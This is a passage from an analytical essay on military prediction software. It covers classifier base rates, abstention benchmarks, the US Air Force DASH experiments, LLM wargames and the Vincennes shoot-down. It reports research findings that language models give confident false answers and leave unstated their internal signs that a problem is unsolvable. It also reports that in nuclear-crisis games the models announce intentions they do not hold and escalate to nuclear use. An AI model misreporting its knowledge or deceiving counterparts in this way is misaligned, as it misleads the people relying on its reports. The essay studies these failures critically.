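The same calculation is easier to do in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a contact is a threat by d / f, which here is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, while odds of 1 to 49 become 19 to 49, or 28 per cent.

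In peacetime, the captain would fire only if the probability that a contact was a threat was at least 0.9. An alarm from this classifier raises the probability that high only if at least 32 per cent of all contacts are threats, which would be an extraordinary share near a civil air route. In wartime, the captain's threshold is 0.2, and an alarm is enough to meet it if at least 1.3 per cent of contacts are threats.

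If the crew know the new base rate, they can correct for it with simple arithmetic. If they do not, they can estimate it roughly from the number of alarms, because the classifier flags half of all objects when half are threats and 6.8 per cent when 2 per cent are. This estimate is unreliable when threats are rare. Among 100 contacts, a base rate of 2 per cent would produce about seven alarms and no threats at all would produce about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

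A rise in alarms can also mislead the crew. Suppose that local fishing boats confuse the classifier, so that it now flags 10 per cent of harmless contacts and alarms rise to 117 in every 1,000 contacts. A crew who assumed that the error rates had not changed would conclude that about 7 per cent of contacts were threats, when the true figure was still 2 per cent. They would trust the alarms more, even though the share that were correct had fallen to 16 per cent.

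### Cues that change their meaning

When only the base rate changes, the evidence is as strong as before, so the 19 in the calculation above still applies. If the link between a cue and its meaning changes, the 19 is wrong too.

Suppose that in peacetime 80 per cent of hostile aircraft fly with their transponders silent, compared with 2 per cent of airliners. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 40. If 2 per cent of aircraft are hostile, a silent one has a 45 per cent probability of being hostile. Then war breaks out, and jamming and frightened airlines raise the share of silent airliners to 40 per cent. Silence now only doubles the odds, so if 2 per cent of aircraft are still hostile, the probability is about 4 per cent. Software trained in peacetime still gives 45 per cent, so with the wartime threshold of 0.2, the ship would fire on an aircraft that is almost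 certainly an airliner.

Probasco and colleagues note that civilian models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A shop finds out within days that its sales forecast was wrong, but a ship's crew may never learn what a silent aircraft was. The crew and their software's engineers therefore lack the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential for human experts.

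### Facts that never reach the software

In Meehl's example, a professor stayed at home because he had broken his leg, a fact missing from the table used to predict his behaviour. More training on the same table would not have helped. Military systems can also miss decisive facts for ordinary administrative reasons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in 2026 the U.S. military overlooked a note identifying a target at Minab as a school.

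The gaps in military data also follow a pattern. Probasco and colleagues note that some friendly units have poor communications and do not report their position reliably, while a single sensor may fill the data stream with reports from one small area. Some enemies are also better at hiding than others. A map built from such data shows the forces that are easiest to see. Software trained on it could classify a district as safe when nobody has been able to look there.

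### An enemy who adapts

An enemy may study a targeting system for weaknesses. Suppose half of all objects are threats, and the enemy finds a disguise that cuts the classifier's detection rate from 95 to 20 per cent. Among 1,000 objects, the classifier now flags 100 real threats and 25 harmless objects. Its alarms are still right 80 per cent of the time, so a crew who check only the alarms may think it is working fairly well. But 400 of the 875 unflagged objects, or 46 per cent, are threats, compared with 5 per cent before the disguise. Somebody has to inspect unflagged objects to discover this.

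The enemy may also target the people who give the software its goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more disinformation, subversion and moral controversy intended to divide an alliance or turn a public against a war. If an army depends on its people to decide what its machines should do, confusing those people may be easier than fooling the machines. They suggest that such wars could last longer and settle less, though they present this forecast as speculation.

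### Predicting physics and predicting people

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework in 2025 to help commanders decide when to rely on decision-support software. The framework covers the system's scope, its data, and how it and its operators work together. Scope means the tasks and settings the system has been tested for, and a shift in context takes the system outside that scope.

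An unclear scope is itself a risk. In a 2024 paper that sets out an earlier version of the framework, Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy". Such a product might identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a drone. It answers every request in the same fluent English, so its user can't easily tell which of those tasks anyone has tested.

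The framework's most useful distinction is between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because engineers understand its flight and can test their calculations. Even with well-understood physics and enormous quantities of data, weather forecasts are reliable for only about a week. People's intentions follow no such laws, and observers can infer them only from words and actions. There are also few examples to learn from, since recorded uprisings number in the hundreds at most. Simulations cannot easily supply more data, because their builders would first need to understand how people make the decisions being simulated.

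Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few models of battle that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* says that asking whether a system is reliable works fairly well if the system classifies objects or summarises information, but less well if it predicts enemy behaviour or recommends a plan.

Many military questions involve predicting both physical events and human decisions. Physics determines where a missile in flight will land, but whether the enemy will launch another depends on what the enemy decides. A system that predicts landing points very well may give its users too much confidence in its predictions of further launches.

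CSET also warns that some uncertainty can't be reduced, like the doubt that remained about the unidentified aircraft even when the probability was exactly right. Probasco and colleagues give the enemy's next move as a military example and compare it to an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. Software could predict a careless opponent to some extent by finding patterns in their choices. But a careful opponent can choose at random, and a careless one can start to do so after losing a few rounds.

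The wording of a forecast can make these limits easier or harder to see. Probasco and colleagues contrast a message that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one stating that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three warning signs. The second message gives a commander reason to ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled this one.

CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and adjust or withdraw it when conditions change. The advice is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that conditions have changed.

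### Cheap prediction, scarce data and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay use economics to argue that better machines will make people more important in war. When one product becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread helps butter sellers. Machine learning has made prediction cheap. Prediction needs data and a judgement about what to do with the result, so both become more valuable. Both are harder to get in war than in online retail, where a shop has millions of recorded sales and a clear aim. An army has unreliable data about an enemy who hides, and its allies, ministers and officers may disagree about what they are fighting for.

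Goldfarb and Lindsay support their argument with earlier waves of automation, each of which created new work for people elsewhere. Industrial machinery moved troops and delivered fire, and digital networks later collected and distributed information. Guided weapons, for example, allowed a smaller force to hit precise targets, but people still had to find those targets, and headquarters grew. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to put similar demands on junior soldiers, who will have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and sometimes reprogram the system in the field.

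Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is about how much armies will need human judgement, and it gives no reason to expect that judgement to be good. In the economic model behind it, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. They define judgement as the effortful thinking needed to work out that payoff, and they find that prediction and judgement make each other more valuable "as long as judgment is not too difficult". A captain who cannot work out how bad each possible mistake would be may take the safe option whatever the machine predicts, and in that case a better prediction would not help. Goldfarb and Lindsay's thesis therefore probably fits intelligence work and planning better than the hardest decisions in war.

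*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) goes further and argues that AI cannot reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic situation. It concedes that human decisions in the chaos of war are "far from perfect", and claims only that experience, emotion, culture and luck give people "a sporting chance". Its argument draws on Boyd and on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for a test of its claims.

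One reply to these arguments is that they were made about older machines. A classifier with a fixed set of inputs has no input for the news that an airliner with an electrical failure is diverting past the ship, but an officer can type that news into a language model. Tests support part of this reply. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave models short documents and asked for a fact stated in them, and the answers were almost always right. But finding a stated fact is easier than working out what it implies about a radar track, and somebody must still know the fact and pass it on.

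The few-shot learning that Hill and Gerras point to also eases the shortage of data, but a model may give an answer even when the examples are not enough to determine one. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a test for this, which takes a language puzzle that can be solved from a handful of examples and deletes one that the solution needs. Each unsolvable puzzle is then paired with a solvable version, so the test can show whether a model distinguishes between them.

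The other reply is that people lack the same data. No analyst has lived through hundreds of invasions, and an officer who never hears about the diverted airliner is no better informed than the software. Probasco and colleagues argue that traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI where observations are scarce, because analysts understand more of the context. This is plausible for an analyst who has followed one country for years, but they do not compare analysts with AI, and the experts in Tetlock's study forecast badly despite having plenty of context. Brenner argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that gaps in data will prevent AI from ending intelligence surprises, which human analysts have not ended either.

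### Whether models know when to abstain

A system that cannot predict well may still be useful if it abstains, or declines to give a definite answer. How sure it should be before answering depends on how serious a mistake would be, as it does for a captain deciding whether to fire. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) applies this principle in a test of models that handle both pictures and text. Under one scoring scheme, a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining scores 0, so answering gains points on average if the model is more than 25 per cent likely to be right. Under the other scheme, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, which raises the threshold to 80 per cent. A well-calibrated model should therefore abstain more often under the second scheme.

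In 2025 models were poor at abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that had no good answer as posed. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 24 per cent in the two models that were compared with their ordinary versions. These models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not state that it was. The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so its scores are out of date, but its questions are still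 used.

In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,000 questions about invented people, places or organisations, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a value blacked out of a document. Claude 5 Sonnet gave a false answer without any qualification to 16 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini to 63 per cent. Newer models were not always more careful, as the old Claude 3 Haiku and the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku both gave such answers to 11 per cent. Greater caution could also mean fewer correct answers. Claude 5 Sonnet gave nearly four times as many as Claude 4.5 Haiku.

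When the models gave a definite answer, the average gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy was 14 percentage points for Claude 5 Sonnet and 74 for Gemma 4 31B. With a gap as large as Gemma's, a stated probability is useless for any decision that depends on whether the probability passes a threshold.

The questions with invented names come closest to military deception, since a false report might well mention a unit that does not exist. Models differed most on these questions, and their ranking changed on the blacked-out documents, where Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to eleventh and Nova Pro rose from tenth to first. A model that recognises an invented regiment may therefore still make up the missing grid reference in a real report. The researchers tested only 14 models, and the ranking could be different in a larger group. They also barred the models from searching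 for information or reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to systems that do both.

Developers can train models to abstain more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a model for answering factual questions within its knowledge and abstaining from others. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions within the model's knowledge stayed about the same. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it suggests that the poor results elsewhere come partly from what developers choose to reward. Public rankings give them little reason to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that current leaderboards do not distinguish between two models with 85 per cent accuracy when one abstains on 5 per cent of questions and the other on 40 per cent. By contrast, the foreword to the US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data*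 (2026) attributes future advantage partly to systems that expose uncertainty.

Better abstention would have helped with Simpson's missiles, because the new images differed visibly from the old ones. It would do less for the ship whose software was trained on peacetime transponder data. A silent aircraft looks like thousands of silent aircraft in the training data, so the software is unlikely to abstain. It is even less likely to abstain when an aircraft is well disguised, because the enemy has deliberately made it look ordinary. To catch either problem, the crew need information from outside the system, such as a warning that airlines have changed their procedures or a record of what earlier silent contacts turned out to be.

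## Experiments that gave people and machines the same military task

Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, work on the same planning problems as newly written software. The experiments are much closer to military work than the parole boards and clinics Meehl wrote about.

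The experiments use a model of command that the Air Force developed in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. One is whether an object should become a target. The next is which available weapon best suits that target. A third is what else the attack needs, such as refuelling or a way past the enemy's air defences, and this produces a course of action. Each of the first three DASH rounds covered one of these decisions. After the first round, in April 2025, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

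### Two accounts of DASH-2

DASH-2 was an experiment in matching weapons to targets, held in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this task unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help the crews. The Air Force then compared crews working with and without the software.

Two accounts of the results appeared within days of each other. Henley reported in a press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone and was about as accurate as they were. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the series, told reporters that staff had made three courses of action in about 16 minutes and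 the tools had made ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times the rate. Claude was more cautious than Henley, adding that not all of the machines' plans were viable.

The errors were subtle. The general's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The software had left out a real fact, although "hallucination" usually means an invented one. The omission resembles Meehl's broken leg, but bad weather is much more common.

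The two accounts are compatible, because software can be as accurate as people even if both are often wrong. The release gives no figure for the crews, but it mentions one tool whose recommendations were 70 per cent valid and would have passed 90 per cent with a change to a single algorithm. If the crews were also right about 70 per cent of the time, the release could correctly claim equal accuracy and the general could correctly warn that some plans would fail. The accounts may also concern different outputs, since the release describes pairs of weapons and targets while the general spoke of courses of action. The release was also promoting the programme, while the general was explaining why a person would still have to check the plans.

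The eight seconds do not include the time needed to check the plans. Suppose that 70 per cent of a tool's plans are viable and an officer checks them one by one until three have passed. This takes 4.3 checks on average, so using the tool is faster than the staff's 16 minutes if each check takes less than about 3.7 minutes. That assumes the officer catches every bad plan. An officer who missed half of them would approve 85 of every 100 plans, and 15 of those 85, about 18 per cent, would fail. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

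Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew could read that many during a battle, so the software would also have to rank them well. The release includes no results for ranking.

### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In the next round, in September 2025, the software and the battle managers had to produce courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the people's plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software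 took less than one.

This claim is much stronger than the one for DASH-2, and the gap is too large to dismiss. But the claim compares the best tool with people in general. Neither the release nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* gives a score for the other tools or for the best human crew.

Choosing the best tool after scoring makes it look better than it is, because the tool with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. If six tools were equally good, with 80 per cent of their plans viable in the long run, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent. Luck would not explain the whole gap between the top-scoring tool and the people, however. If all six tools were only as good as the people, with 48 per cent of plans viable, the highest score would average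 only about 60 per cent.

The best tool's performance also matters because an air force can copy that software to every crew, which it cannot do with its best planner. The benefit depends on whether the winning tool would do as well on new problems.

The people were working outside their expertise. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given them problems beyond their normal training, allowed them one hour, and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we should not expect good intuition from people who have not practised a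 task, so the 48 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how experienced planners do on familiar work.

The problems were new to the software too. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It set out the commander's intentions and included spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets. Ohlund said that the people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the best software retained all of it. Much of the software's advantage may therefore have come from memory. A useful further test would give one group of crews a searchable table of the same figures. If their plans improved to nearly 97 per cent, the Air Force could get the same benefit from a tool much simpler than AI.

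The winning company's developers had also put every spreadsheet into a consistent form and translated the written guidance into something their software could use. Neither the 19-minute nor the one-minute time includes this work. That would matter little if the same data served for months, but in a war, stocks run down, bases close and the enemy brings in new missiles. Somebody would have to prepare the data again after each change, perhaps in a hurry.

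The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The general's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 involved cloud and an infrared sensor, so DASH-3 is weak evidence that the software had learned to avoid that kind of mistake.

A viable plan may also fall well short of a good one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first but came to find the tools useful, called some of their output "about 80% solutions" and a starting point for people to build on. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

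Producing courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions, and errors accumulate across them. If software made each decision correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only about 67 per cent of the time. People checking the work between stages could raise that figure, and it would also change if some errors made later ones more likely. The score for one decision is therefore not enough to work out how well software would perform across all 13.

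The largest uncertainty is what "viable and tactically valid" meant. The release does not explain who judged the plans, how many they judged, or whether they knew which ones came from software. A tender for a DASH round on courses of action, reposted by BidNet Direct, lists questions the Air Force wanted to answer, including how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would notice or miss, how fast and error-free its decisions would be, and how confident the operator would be in the software's solution. The answers depend on what counts as an error.

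### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's software might recommend what to do about a target, another's might rank the weapons, and a third's might build the course of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six.

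That is encouraging, but the team had also had a week's practice. The Air Force could separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the software and half without it, then swapping them. The participants also evaluated the software, and gave their criticisms to developers sitting directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but it makes the evaluations less reliable because people who have helped to shape a tool over two weeks are not neutral judges of it.

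Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The release does not include a percentage of viable plans to compare with the 97 and 48 per cent.

Another DASH round followed in July. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (September 2026), crews did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' software, and the rules of engagement changed while they worked. Comparing the same crews with and without that software is closer to the choice an air force faces than comparing software with people. But the release gives no scores either, so the 2025 figures are still the most specific from the series.

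### Language models on a theatre army staff

The DASH tools were built for one task and worked from a defined set of facts. In a less controlled setting, the U.S. Army War College gave general-purpose language models to officers who plan for a theatre army, the headquarters responsible for land forces across a region. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that, in work with such officers at U.S. Army Northern Command, the models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain information beyond the amount of text they could hold at once. Staff need all three abilities to work out, for example, whether enough fuel can reach a port in time.

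Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises in more detail. In a game on 18 July 2025, one team had Donovan, a product of the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of problems in earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it on the grounds that the machine had approved it. Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly cost the team the game. (Other experiments have studied how people take advice from machines under more controlled conditions.)

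In the other exercise, on 1 July, army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. But the students never considered Taiwan, and it did not appear in the software's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news.

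Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such software cannot perform abductive reasoning, by which they mean making inferences about a problem that has no precedent. The exercise does not support so broad a claim. A connection between China and Taiwan is not unprecedented, and GPT-4o's training material would have contained a great deal about it. The software may have failed to mention Taiwan because neither the scenario nor the students' papers did, and a different question might have prompted it to. The students, who could reason about new problems, also missed the connection. The exercise does show that a second opinion adds little if the person and the machine start from the same incomplete description.

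Wilcox and Metcalf fairly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They give no scores for teams with and without the software, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The exercises are still useful beside DASH because they let officers use the software as they ordinarily would. DASH-3's organisers gave the software the facts it needed, and the software's developers had time to prepare those facts. The staff officers asked for a plan without making sure that the software had information about their resources.

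### Experts and simulated experts in a Taiwan crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models in a wargame about a crisis between nuclear powers. The wargame was designed to have no best answer. Evaluators can check whether an aircraft in a plan has enough fuel, but experts may disagree about the best response to a nuclear crisis even after they know how it ended.

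In one experiment, 214 people with backgrounds in national security, including military officers, intelligence staff, officials and academics, worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president on a fictional confrontation in 2026 between a U.S. aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis.

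The game had two moves. In the first, teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon and chose other responses. Lamparth and colleagues varied how accurate the weapon was said to be and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. China wanted to escalate in some teams' games and to preserve the status quo in others. A team's choices in the first move did not affect the situation it faced in the second.

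Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then played separately from the people. In each game, one model received the briefing and descriptions of six imaginary team members, wrote out their discussion and gave the team's decisions. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

Across the two moves, a statistical test found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could easily miss a real but modest difference, so these counts probably overstate the agreement. The newer models matched people on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will behave more like a human expert.

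In the first move, however, all three models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon, though only to help with targeting. In the second move, all three recommended increasing domestic arms production. The models also differed from one another, so a planner who switched models could have received different advice about the same crisis. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to recommend firing on Chinese vessels and letting the weapon work fully automatically.

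When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to protecting Americans, which came first on the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire.

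The models wrote poor discussions. Human teams argued, while the simulated experts made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5. When the discussions were longer, the models chose more aggressive actions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams and took GPT-4o further from them. All three also chose more actions in total, which made them less like the human teams.

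Lamparth and colleagues then changed who the imaginary players were. In one version every member of the team was a strict pacifist, and in another every member was an aggressive sociopath. The models' choices did not differ significantly, so the players' characters apparently had little effect on them. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to predict what a particular group of leaders would do.

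These models are now outdated, and the preferences found in them are weak evidence of what current models prefer. The method remains more useful than those findings. The experiments gave people and machines the same briefing and options, and varied details one at a time to find out which ones changed the result.

### Models against models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put newer models into longer and more dangerous crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

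On every turn, both models first assessed the situation and forecast what the other would do. Each then announced an intention, not necessarily its real one, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The models saw descriptions of the 30 possible actions, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the new action but did not know it was unintended.

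Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear use was less common but still frequent. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full exchange.

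Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and the models chose none of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing in the open-ended games, and above the threat of a strategic nuclear strike in those with a deadline. The mix of opponents does not explain the change in results, because GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude Sonnet 4 and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about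 a 3 per cent chance of its six losses including all four open-ended games. However, Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it behaved.

Payne's study has no human players, so it cannot show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been in the same game. He notes that their rates of nuclear use are remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders know that millions of people could die, which is not true of players in a game. It would be fairer to compare the models with experts playing Payne's game under the same rules. Some older evidence suggests that the models would use nuclear weapons more often than the experts.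 Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of early American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, though those models had little in common with today's.

The rules may also have encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the balance between the two sides at the end, so a leader who gave up territory to prevent a war would probably have lost. Payne's briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of what the models wrote about using unpredictability as a tool may have been role-play. He suggests other explanations for the lack of concessions, including the models' training and a belief that any concession would ruin a leader's reputation. He could test these explanations by running the games again with a large penalty for nuclear use, or with calmer leaders.

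Lamparth and colleagues found that language models held back from firing first more often than people did, so their results were more mixed than Payne suggests when he says they found the models significantly more aggressive than experts. Payne's own study uses better models and longer games, in which reputation and deception can develop, but it adds no evidence on how those models compare with people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends the testing of language models to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

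### Scoring decisions that have no right answer

Ohlund says future DASH experiments will present people with problems for which "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to those in war, but they make a figure like 97 per cent harder to interpret.

A plan can still be wrong when no plan is uniquely right. If a bomber lacks the fuel to return, or a missile cannot see its target through cloud, the plan fails whatever the commander wants to achieve. Evaluators can list these requirements before the experiment and check every plan against them without knowing who made it. A high score would then mean that the planner, human or machine, had avoided known mistakes, which is worth a lot under time pressure. (Researchers have also tested language models on whether their choices comply with the law of war.)

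Whether a plan is tactically sound is more a matter of opinion, so it is important to know how often the graders agree. Suppose one experienced officer passes 97 per cent of a tool's plans, and a second disagrees with the first on 20 per cent of them. The second officer must have passed between 77 and 83 per cent. If the Air Force published both officers' grades, readers could see how much the score depended on the grader.

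Forecasts can be checked even in a game that has no best move. Payne compared what each model predicted its opponent would do with what the opponent did. On his scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the average error in open-ended games was 85 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini 3 Flash. Such averages can hide the most important errors. In one game with a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to winning and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Human experts could make the same forecasts from the same record, which would allow a direct comparison of how well people and models predict an opponent's actions in a crisis.

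Researchers can also test whether a decision changes for good reasons. China's attitude ought to affect the advice in a crisis over Taiwan, and in Lamparth's game it affected the choices of people and all three models. The amount of simulated conversation should matter much less, yet it made the models more aggressive. A planner whose advice depends on such a detail is unreliable, even if nobody can say which advice was correct.

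Agreement with experts is easy to measure, but it doesn't establish that a model's response is good. The 48 teams in Lamparth's game did not all choose the same actions, and their average choice may have been a mistake. A model that disagreed with them might have responded recklessly, or its response might have accounted for something they had missed. Judging one response better than another requires deciding how much risk to American sailors is acceptable to avoid a wider war. The president ranked three priorities but did not say how much of one to give up for another. If a government settled that question before the game, evaluators could estimate how well each response served its aims. They would then be scoring predictions about the consequences, while the government would still decide what mattered.

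## Three incidents in air defence and missile warning

Researchers can repeat a wargame, but it puts no lives at risk, so people who argue about automation in war often turn to real incidents. Three come up repeatedly. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. In 1983 a Soviet officer judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

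### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system connected a powerful radar to computers and displays. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected its output. They present this as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine.

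The official inquiry does not support that claim. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and his team had the ship's data tapes, from which analysts reconstructed the flight second by second. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily inside an air corridor and sending a transponder code in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that decision.

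The aircraft's label was wrong from the start. The American task force in the Gulf had a standing rule that ships should label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes after the airliner took off, a crew member changed its label to F-14, a fighter that Iran also flew, so the ship's large display showed the airliner as an F-14.

The popular version is partly true. Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But those data were a height, a speed, a position and a code, which somebody still had to interpret.

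The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 because of a military transponder code, Mode II 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The officer in charge of identification had selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway. The design of the device he used to question transponders made the crew's mistake easy to make, because the device did not follow the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds, it kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of the weather, and the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a Mode II code from the airliner.

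According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline schedule and reported that no flight was due. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The ship had received its first airline timetable from the task force only five days earlier.

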